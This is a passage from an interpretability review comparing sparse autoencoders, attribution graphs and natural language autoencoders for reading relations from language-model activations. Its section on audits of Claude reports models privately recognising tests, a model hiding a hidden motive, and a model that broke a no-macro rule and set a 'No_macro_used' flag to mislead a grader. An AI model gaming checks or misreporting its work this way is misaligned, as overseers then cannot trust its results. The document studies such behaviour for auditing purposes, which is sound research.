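Replacing the dictionary made a large difference, but replacing the encoder made little. With the true directions, accuracy on the new combinations was about 97 percent at every size tested, so the task was solvable. With up to 500 concepts, the solver reached 92 percent using a dictionary it learned itself, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe on the raw activations. SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over the probe.

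More data didn't help the SAEs. In a problem with 100 concepts, the solver's recovery score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and a JumpReLU SAE got worse as the data increased.

The TopK design was a partial exception. With 100 concepts, its features had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, so the dictionary was not the main problem there. This advantage disappeared at larger sizes. With 5,000 concepts, a TopK SAE activated about the right number of features, but only about 3 percent of them were correct. The solver also failed to learn good directions at that size, and its recovery score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 concepts. Learning a large dictionary therefore seems hard in general, not only for SAEs.

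It is unclear how far this applies to language models, since nobody knows their true concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared the methods on eight text-classification tasks using activations from Gemma-2-2B. The solver averaged 95.8 percent, a probe on the raw activations 95.6 percent and a TopK SAE 94.6 percent. The ranking matches that in the artificial experiments, but the tests withheld no combinations of concepts, so they don't show that SAEs for language models fail on new ones.

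The combinations in these experiments are also unordered sets. Even the solver with the true dictionary recovers only which concepts are active, so it would give the same result for both sentences about the dog and the man unless the concepts included roles.

### Hierarchies

Absorption arises when one concept implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", so some researchers have designed dictionaries for hierarchies of concepts. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the one-step encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains.

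Suppose "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "dog" is (0, 1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). "Dog" and "cat" are similar to each other, and both are at right angles to "animal". The activation (1, 0.9, 0) contains "animal" at strength 1 and "dog" at strength 0.9. A one-step encoder that compares the activation with every feature gets 1 for "animal", 0.9 for "dog" and 0.54 for "cat". A threshold could exclude "cat", but it would also miss "cat" when it is really present at strength 0.5. Matching pursuit removes "animal" first, then "dog", which leaves a remainder of zero, so it does not detect "cat".

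The team compared the designs on an artificial hierarchy of 20 concepts: 11 general ones and nine specific ones, with three specific concepts under each of three general ones. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs (a variant of TopK) absorbed the general concepts into the specific ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, kept the levels apart but distorted the similarities between concepts at the same level. Matching pursuit preserved both the separation between levels and the similarities within them when those similarities were low or moderate, but it also made errors when they were high.

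Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that matching pursuit can assign the wrong strengths because it never revises a choice. If an activation contains "dog" at 1 and "cat" at 0.5, the first step assigns 1.3 to "dog" because the directions for the two concepts overlap, which leaves only 0.32 for "cat". The solver they used avoids this by adjusting all the strengths together.

Most tests of matching pursuit on trained networks used vision models, with only preliminary results for language. *Tree SAE* (2026) is another design for learning hierarchies of features. A hierarchy can make concepts more precise by showing that a dog is a kind of animal, but it doesn't show whether the dog is biting or being bitten, because being an agent is a relation to an event, not a more specific kind of dog.

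### Concepts that form curves

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents colours, ages and temperatures in curved arrangements, as it does the days of the week. A manifold is, roughly, a smooth curve or surface. When the team moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the arrangement.

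A circle lies in a plane, so a few features could represent all seven days, with their strengths giving each day's position on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. Alternatively, each feature could respond to only one part of the curve. The team trained five kinds of SAE on activations from layer 19 and found a mixture of these two patterns, which they call dilution. Many overlapping features shared each curve, and reconstructing it took far more features than the number of dimensions it occupied.

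To represent years, for example, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. The year 1987 would then appear as "ends in 7" and "1980s", which a reader can easily combine. But an activation that contains both 1987 and 1992 would show "ends in 7", "ends in 2", "1980s" and "1990s". The same list fits 1982 and 1997, because the dictionary splits each year into parts without binding each digit to its decade.

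To find features that belong together, the team modelled which ones tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 if it is not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it is active overall. After accounting for all the other features, a large positive $J_{ij}$ means that features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, and a large negative one means that they tend not to be. Either can indicate that the features share a curve. For example, features for Monday and Thursday belong to the same circle but are rarely active at once. Comparing the features' directions did not find these groups.

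The method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for measurement error and uncertainty in scientific texts. The researchers regard the method as a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups. Grouping features this way recovers a concept's values and their order, such as Wednesday coming before Thursday, but not who did something on Wednesday.

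Other designs, such as the one from Hindupur and colleagues, build the geometry into the dictionary, but that one also has no special way to represent roles.

### Features that interact

The standard decoder adds features together, so it can represent a combination only as the sum of its parts or as a separate feature. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, added terms for pairs and triples of features. Up to pairs, the decoder is

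$$\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is the usual direction of feature $i$, $b_{ij}$ is an extra direction for the pair and $\lambda_2$ sets the weight of all the pair terms. Features for "star" and "coffee" can then jointly produce a direction for Starbucks that neither produces alone. Storing a separate direction for every pair would take too many weights, so the design builds them all from a small shared set. On GPT-2 small this added only about 3 percent to the size of the SAE.

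The strength of a learned pair's interaction had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often its two features were active at the same token, so the pairs don't simply reflect which features occur together. A language model rated 12 percent of 70,000 pairs with noticeable interactions as highly interpretable combinations. Single features from the new design scored about 8 percentage points higher on text-classification tasks, averaged across four models.

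Steering gave further support. When the team strengthened the new features for "Canada" and "oil" in GPT-2, the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with Keystone XL, while features from a standard SAE led to the Trans Mountain pipeline. In 21 of 27 such combinations, the new features promoted the intended word more than the standard ones did. But the team added only the two ordinary directions, $a_i + a_j$, and left out the pair's own direction. The result therefore shows that training with interactions improves the individual features, but it doesn't directly test the interaction terms.

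The formula also limits the design in two ways. First, the extra term depends only on how active the two features are. If "star" and "coffee" are as active in a text about a film star drinking coffee as in one about Starbucks, the decoder adds the same Starbucks direction to both, and only other features can distinguish them. Second, the construction makes $b_{ij}$ equal to $b_{ji}$, and $z_i z_j$ equals $z_j z_i$. A pair of features for "dog" and "man" therefore contributes the same thing whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog, so the interactions can represent roles only if the features already encode them.

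*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) applied a similar idea to OpenLLaMA-3B, to capture how "surprise" means something different next to "birthday" than next to "diagnosis". Adding a linear correction and an interaction term reduced the reconstruction error by 41 percent. But most of the benefit to the model's outputs came from the linear correction, which reduced their distortion by 50.9 percent on its own, compared with 51.9 percent for both together. The interaction term is again symmetric, so it doesn't encode roles.

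### Attribution graphs

Rather than changing the dictionary, researchers can trace how its features affect one another on a particular prompt. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, show active features as nodes and their direct effects as arrows. The usual method replaces the MLP layers with a dictionary-based substitute and holds the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. The input to each feature then becomes a simple sum:

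$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s\to t} + \text{constant}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is its effect on feature $t$ per unit of activity. If a "web" feature has activity 2 and effect 0.9 on "spider", it contributes 1.8. An "animal" feature with activity 1 and effect 0.4 contributes 0.4. Researchers remove the weak arrows, then test the remaining paths by changing features in the original model.

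An attribution graph can show whether one feature contributed to another, which can't be determined from a list of features or the order in which they appear. In the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21 rising before 42. A graph could show whether a feature for 21 contributed to a feature for 42, and whether a feature for doubling did too.

However, the arrows in these graphs represent cause and effect, not roles. Suppose a model reads "The dog bit the man" and then has to name the one who was bitten. A graph might show a strong arrow from "man" to the answer, which would reveal whom the model took to be bitten. But the model may have found "man" by matching binding identifiers through attention, and a graph with fixed attention patterns takes the result of that match as given, so it wouldn't explain why the model retrieved "man". If the prompt contained no question,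 there might be no answer to trace back from.

A graph also has the faults of its dictionary. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to make circuits of features harder to describe. For example, a graph for the word "short" might have an arrow straight from "short" to the letter S, while graphs for other words beginning with S would have a "starts with S" step in between. The graphs would look different even if the model did the same thing in each case. Anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct can appear only as an unlabelled error.

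### The case for dictionaries

Defenders of sparse dictionaries can accept much of this and still argue that the dilemma is less severe than it looks. A dictionary would need 100 million features only if every proposition needed its own. The experiment by Zhang and McCoy suggests that propositions can share features, because features for 159 role-specific parts covered nearly 30,000 sentences.

Dictionaries also contain features that do more than name things. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on a large share of tokens. Some of them track position in the text, and others relate to binding information to its context. When the researchers removed the directions these features covered and trained new SAEs, the new SAEs learned few such features. The features therefore seem to reflect something in the model itself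 rather than errors of training.

A single feature can express something like negation. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2, a vision model. Some features were active everywhere in an image except on a particular object, yet became inactive when the researchers removed the object. Such a feature might mean "the rabbit is in this picture, but not here", or, as the team notes, it might collect evidence about the object from its surroundings. Either way, a label such as "rabbit" or "background" would not capture what the feature responds to.

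Another defence is that many failures come from reading features one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE which reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, even if it spreads a curve over many features. On this view, two training runs may find different features because they divided the same curve differently. Changing one feature may also fail to steer a model because it pushes the activation off the curve. This is a good reason to study groups of features, but it helps an auditor little until someone has found the right groups.

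*Position* (2025) makes the more modest case that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts. A dictionary can be useful for this even if it is incomplete or its features have exceptions. An auditor could treat an unexpected feature as a lead, train a probe for the concept, and then use other methods to check who or what the concept applies to.

The stronger claim, that dictionaries can recover roles, needs a harder test than fixed sentences. Researchers could train an SAE on ordinary text and look for a "dog as agent" feature that is active for both "the dog bit the man" and "the man was bitten by the dog", but not for "the man bit the dog". They could then add a second event with the dog as its patient and check whether the features still indicate which role the dog has in each event.

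## Descriptions of internal states in free text

A sentence states how its concepts relate, while a dictionary of features leaves the reader to work this out from a list, even if it has separate features for "dog as agent" and "dog as patient". Dawlah and colleagues give the example of "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model", which contain the same concepts in a different order. "The model does not plan to deceive the user" adds negation, and "the model suspects that the user plans to deceive it" adds an attitude. Grammar covers all of these cases, so nobody has to list the possible propositions in advance.

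Activations often contain the information needed for such a sentence, since the same team's probes could read roles from full activations almost perfectly. A tool that turns the whole activation into text could therefore report roles in principle. But a sentence makes more claims than a list of words. The list "dog, bite, man" doesn't specify who bit whom, while a sentence such as "the dog bit the man" does, and it would read just as fluently if the roles were wrong.

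### Decoding an activation inside a second prompt

The first free-text methods relied on a model's existing ability to write. Ghandeharioun and colleagues set out a general procedure in *Patchscopes* (2024):

1. Run the model on the text of interest and save the activation at one token and one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that calls for a description, such as one that leads up to the name of a city, and choose a token in it as a placeholder.
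3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the activation at the placeholder with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue writing.

The logit lens is a special case in which the saved activation goes straight to the last layer. Kaplan and colleagues used the same kind of patch to have Llama 2 repeat a whole word from the activation at the word's last token. The procedure needs no training if the same model processes both prompts, but with two different models, researchers first have to fit a map between their activation spaces.

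This method is weak because the model has never learned to interpret a transplanted activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on facts such as a country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in 38 percent of cases, even though the test tried every layer of the second run and counted a success at any of them. The same model scored 64 percent when it read the original text instead.

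### Models trained to answer questions about activations

LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains one model to describe another's internal states in free text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the method. A commercial language model writes "control prompts" that give the target model a certain goal or persona, along with questions and answers about that goal or persona. The researchers save the target model's activations as it processes each prompt, then fine-tune a second model to answer the questions from those activations. They know the correct answers because they planted the goal or persona themselves.

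In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training. They added classification tasks and predicting the text around an activation, which needs no labels because any document supplies the answers. Each addition improved the results. In one demonstration, they tested the activation oracle on a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game of hinting at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named both the game and the word, "tree".

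An oracle is convenient when an auditor knows what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10 percent in either direction. For a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a fabricated explanation about users choosing a memorable brand name. They used a minimal training recipe, which probably made both problems worse.

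Oracles' answers also come without a confidence estimate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate confidence, using models with secret words. For free-text answers, the best method was to measure how often twenty sampled answers agreed. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better. A missing answer is harder to interpret because, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out, an activation can contain a concept that the oracle can't put into words.

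### Natural language autoencoders

The paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic is mainly about the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no questions or labelled answers. It consists of two modified copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt with the activation in place of one token and writes four or five short passages describing the activation. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the activation from this text alone. It has the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map.

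Training minimises the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{AV}(h)}\big[\|h-\text{AR}(z)\|^2\big]$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length one, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer AV, and AR is the reconstructor. Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
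2. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each new activation. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that the reconstructor can use to rebuild the activation accurately. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions.

A penalty in the second stage keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the first. The first stage is necessary because some early runs without it degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions kept improving.

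The team measures quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The first stage reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. The oracle lens adds up phrase vectors regardless of order, but the reconstructor reads the description as continuous text. It can therefore give different vectors for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", though it isn't guaranteed to.

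NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. The second stage of training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each description covers one layer at one position and takes about 500 tokens of output, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Findings from audits of Claude

The best-known results concern models that recognise a test without mentioning it. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. They flagged the transcript if a grader model found at least one description that referred to a test or benchmark.

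Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, this method found signs that the model suspected it was being tested. It found such signs in less than 1 percent of real conversations with Claude. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the rate was 16 percent, although the model never mentioned being tested.

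These rates don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. If the flagged descriptions were spread at random, a rate of 26 percent per transcript would mean only about one description in 170 referred to a test. The comparison with real conversations is more informative, because the same procedure almost never flagged those conversations.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the team changed conditions that should affect that belief. Steering the model towards representations of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Making prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though some of the differences were within the noise.

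Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that a state representing artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to that difference in the same way. The evidence therefore supports the topic of the descriptions better than it supports attributing to the model, as they do, a belief that it is being tested.

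NLAs can also miss this awareness. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6's responses mentioned being tested more often than the NLA's descriptions did. This is partly because the team sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, but the descriptions did not refer to a test even at tokens right next to such a mention.

The descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. They mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The team then confirmed a cause by finding training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

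An NLA's description can include a purpose, as an example from Claude Mythos Preview shows. The model used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA described this as a trick to mislead a grader. A list containing "macro", "grader" and "mislead" would not have shown who was misleading whom. Anthropic also reports that auditors looking for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with NLAs, compared with under 3 percent with other tools.

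### Why a fluent description may be wrong

The main objection to free-text methods has five steps:

1. The describer is a language model, with its own knowledge and a talent for plausible text.
2. An activation contains enough information to recover much of the text that the target model has read.
3. The describer can therefore guess what a model would probably be thinking about that text, without finding the thought in the activation.
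4. In an NLA, the reward depends only on the reconstruction. It doesn't penalise a false detail that leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and it favours a false or meaningless phrase that both models have learned to use as a code.
5. A fluent description with a good reconstruction score can therefore be false, including in the claims that matter most to an auditor.

As a toy example of the fourth step, suppose the target model has read that a dog bit a man, and the activation is (0.8, 0.6).

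| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "The dog bit the man" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 |
| "The man bit the dog" | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 |
| "Share prices fell" | (1, 0) | 0.40 |
| "Seven violins in the lake" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 |

The reconstructor distinguishes dogs from share prices but ignores roles, so training does not favor the first description over the second. The last description would earn the highest reward if training had led the two models to use it as a code for this activation. Only the penalty for departing from the original writing style would make it less likely.

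Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. They tested for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Each change made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and this effect did not grow during training. If the reconstructions had relied on a code that depended on particular wording, they should have become much worse.

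They argue that the verbalizer can't merely copy the whole input, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens long and the activations come from longer texts. But some descriptions do quote sentences from the input, and a verbalizer could still recover the gist within the length limit and guess the rest.

The team acknowledges that NLAs confabulate. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though this result was very noisy. The team therefore recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings by another method.

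This advice is sensible, but it gives up some of the advantage of sentences over lists of words. A list can already convey a theme such as deception, and who deceives whom is a detail within that theme. The checks on individual claims also cover only claims about the input text. Repetition may be weaker evidence for claims about the model's reasoning, because a verbalizer could make the same wrong guess at several neighbouring tokens.

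### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

The easiest way to test whether a describer uses anything beyond the text is to ask it about facts that the text doesn't contain. Li and colleagues showed that a common benchmark can't test this. On six kinds of fact, a model trained with LatentQA averaged 64 percent when answering from Llama's activations, and an ordinary copy of Llama averaged the same when answering from the original text. The researchers then trained another model to rebuild the text from the activations, and answering from the rebuilt text worked about as well on most of the tasks.

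For a stricter test, they fine-tuned the target model on biographies of made-up people. When the people's attributes matched what their names suggested, the LatentQA model named the right country 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes, this fell to 3 percent. When the attributes were made up too, the model scored zero on all six. In the reverse test, only the describing model had learned about the people, and it still gave their attributes correctly 12 to 45 percent of the time. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses, but the information could not have come from the target model.

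A score of zero doesn't prove that the describer failed to read the activations, because the facts might not have been in them. In a version with at most ten options per attribute, linear probes trained on the target's activations were right only 18 to 38 percent of the time. The study also covered 8-billion-parameter models and methods older than NLAs.

Tests in which models hide a secret word favour the newer tools. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three copies of the same model, each fine-tuned to hide a different word. The copies all read the same text, but the natural language autoencoder (NLA) gave a different answer for each. A verbalizer that only recovered the text would have given the same answer for all three.

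In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each fine-tuned copy and used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most copies. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so the copy didn't need to write anything.

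The same team tested combinations of activations that no single text had produced. They added the activations for two words and subtracted a third, as in "king minus man plus woman". With activations taken at the words themselves, the descriptions included the expected fourth word, such as "queen", in 80 to 87 percent of cases across four models, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words included the expected word even more often, so the verbalizer was not simply mentioning an input word and then moving on to a related one.

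NLAs therefore do read information from the vector. The LatentQA results may differ because a model trained to hide one word probably represents it in almost every conversation, whereas a fact about a made-up person may become active only when a task requires it. But all the answers in these tests are single words or short names, so a readout could pass them all without getting any roles right.

### Tests of individual claims

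A description can draw on the activation and still contain many false claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a second judge, which saw only the descriptions, picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 percent of the time.

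One of their examples shows how both can be true. In the source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text had just stated a man's real name, but it gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". Lek and colleagues counted only claims about the source text, not predictions of later text or claims about the model's own processing, so the figures don't show how often claims about the model's thoughts are false.

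The researchers also trained new NLAs with the standard method. The share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found it roughly flat for the Claude models. The two teams used different models and judges, so the trend may not be universal, but neither team found that training reduces confabulation.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to choose between competing descriptions of an activation. The NLA's own description beat descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat a fluent description with one claim changed to something false only 60.2 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. An auditor would therefore get little help from the reconstruction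 score in deciding which of two similar descriptions is true.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed single claims in the descriptions from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Only about 2 percent of 1,517 specific claims had a detectable effect on the reconstruction, though the true share is probably higher because the test misses many real effects. The reconstructions survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that they depend mostly on the gist of the description.

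The evidence on private codes is more reassuring for the released models. In both Denamganaï's test and the Anthropic team's, having an unrelated model reword the descriptions made little difference. But codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard training runs on artificial data, where the true content was known. The reconstructor relied on certain false wordings that a separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored, so swapping in an independent reconstructor is a useful check for such codes.

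In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) changed the summaries used in the first stage of training. An NLA that started from entirely implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3 percent of the statements it produced were implausible. This is evidence against treating the reconstruction score as a measure of truth. The readability and plausibility of a normal NLA's statements must come largely from the summaries it starts with, which are Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

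Some of these faults may be fixable. Lek and colleagues replaced the single reconstructed activation with a model of all the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows it to left or right is informative, but it doesn't improve the standard reward because the average of those two directions is zero. It does improve the new reward. Across three models, the new reward lowered the share of unsupported claims from 78–84 percent to 61–73 percent, which is still most of them, with similar usefulness overall.

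### Checking a stated relation

Descriptions contain relations less often than their grammar allows. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours of language models and edited the prompts to test what caused them. In one case, misleading parameter names caused Gemma-3-27B to misstate the range of a random-number function. It made the error in 26 of 30 responses when the parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

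The researchers then asked another model to predict the effects of such edits. Giving it NLA descriptions, activation oracles or SAE features did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the cause and the behaviour. But the NLA descriptions explicitly connected the two for only 0.6 percent of the real causes, so for these questions their sentences worked much like a list of concepts.

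Some evidence suggests that descriptions carry finer distinctions. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts that give different answers to the same question. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" A judge that saw only the question and two possible answers performed at chance. When the judge also saw the NLA's description, its typical probability for the right answer rose to 68–82 percent, depending on the model. But the 658 pairs covered many kinds of difference, so the result doesn't show how well descriptions convey roles in particular.

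The best worked example of a stated relation comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. A system prompt told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model answered 42 without mentioning the reward. The NLA's descriptions included the idea that even numbers are rewarded, which connects a kind of number to a consequence. To test whether this affected the answer, the team took the following steps:

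1. They took the description at the end of the reward instruction and changed "rewarded" to "penalized".
2. They passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted the first result from the second. The difference, $\Delta$, represents the edit as a direction in activation space.
3. They averaged this direction over five descriptions and added it to the model's activation at that token:

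$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

4. They let the model answer and counted the odd numbers, with $\alpha$ setting the strength of the change.

The model gave odd numbers more often after the reward edit than after a random change of the same kind, and every answer was still a number. In an earlier experiment, the team changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", so the edit contained the word they hoped to see in the output. The reward edit is better evidence because it didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer. However, the original behaviour depends on details of the prompt and sampling, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

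Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker interpretation, in which the added vector acts like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but not that it contained a belief about the reward. The edit also doesn't test the relation itself, because it replaces the concept of reward with that of penalty, and a general sense of penalty might be enough to make the model fall back on what the user asked for.

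A stricter test would keep the same words and change only their arrangement. Researchers could start with "even numbers are rewarded and odd numbers are penalized" and swap "even" and "odd". If the reconstructor ignores the arrangement, the two texts will give nearly the same vector, and the difference between them (swapped minus original) will have no consistent effect. If it represents the relation, adding the difference should make odd answers more common, and subtracting it should make even answers more common. Running the test on prompts with no reward would show whether the difference vector merely adds a new instruction. Researchers could then train a probe on the target model's activations, without relying on the NLA, to check whether the original activation already distinguished the two arrangements.

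## Testing whether a readout captures a complex idea

Swapping "even" and "odd" in a description is one case of a more general test, which works for word lists and feature dictionaries as well as free text. A readout captures a relation if it meets two conditions:

1. It distinguishes two internal states that contain the same concepts in different relations.
2. When researchers change the relation it reports inside the model, and leave the concepts alone, the model's behaviour changes to match.

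The second condition is necessary because a readout can pick up information that the model doesn't use, as the probe that read Alice's height from Bob's tokens did.

### A test with role-swapped sentences

The materials can be simple. Each family has four sentences with the same main words:

| | The dog bites | The man bites |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The dog bit the man. | The man bit the dog. |
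| Passive | The man was bitten by the dog. | The dog was bitten by the man. |

Researchers run the model on each sentence and apply the readout to the activation at the full stop. A judge sees only the readout and has to say who bit whom. As a control, the judge repeats the task with the readout's words in alphabetical order. A family counts as correct only if all four answers are right.

Counting whole families matters because two bad strategies each get half the sentences right. A judge who always picks the more plausible event says the dog did the biting, which is true of two of the four sentences. A judge who assumes that the first animal or person mentioned did the biting is right about the two active sentences. Neither judge gets a whole family right. The numbers below are invented to show how the scores would look for 100 families.

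| Hypothetical readout | Sentences right | Whole families right | Whole families right, alphabetical words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, judge picks the plausible event | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Word list in order of mention | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Free text that gets the roles right in 80 families and states the plausible event in the rest | 90% | 80 | 0 |

If the words in alphabetical order had also scored 80, the roles would have come from the choice of words, such as "victim", and not from their order in the text.

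The intervention uses a prompt such as "The dog bit the man. The one who needs a bandage is the". Suppose the researchers replace the activation at the first full stop with the one from "The man bit the dog", and the answer changes from "man" to "dog" in 70 of 100 trials (again an invented number). Replacing it with the activation from "The man was bitten by the dog" changes the answer in only 3 trials. These results would show that the activation encodes who bit whom and that the model uses this information to answer.

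To test the readout itself, the researchers still need an edit derived from it, such as the difference between the vectors that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) reconstructs from "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". If this edit changes 60 answers, the readout captures something close to the representation the model uses. If it changes only 3, the descriptions may be accurate but depend on something else, such as wording that the describer recovered from the activation. A word lens can't supply such an edit if it produces the same list of words for both sentences.

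Before attributing a failure to the readout, researchers should test whether replacing any single activation has an effect. If none does, the model may be storing the roles at several positions.

### Published tests

Parts of this test already exist. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses pairs of sentences with reversed roles as controls, including "The dog bit the mailman" and "The mailman bit the dog". In many pairs, one version is more plausible, since lions hunt zebras and doctors examine patients far more often than the reverse. These pairs are good for catching a describer that guesses the more plausible version, as long as the test includes both.

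Zhang and McCoy apply this intervention to the prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "actor". They replace one activation with the matching one from a prompt about a linguist, and check whether the answer becomes "linguist". But this changes who is in the sentence as well as who does the seeing. A test of roles alone would take the replacement activation from "the student will see the actor".

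*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) edits two-clause sentences by replacing one subject or object. To do this, it fits a model with six roles, such as "subject of first sentence" and "object of second sentence", to the encoding at the full stop. Because these roles specify the clause, they can keep two events apart, whereas "dog as agent" doesn't show which event the dog belongs to.

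The closest published match to the whole test is the study of the J-space by Dawlah and colleagues. They wrote 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger). For each pair, they varied who acted and who was mentioned first, and they used four grammatical constructions, so word order alone could not reveal the roles. They then split the activation at the end of each sentence and trained linear probes to recover a person's role from each part, a task on which guessing would score 0.50.

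| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder outside the J-space | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
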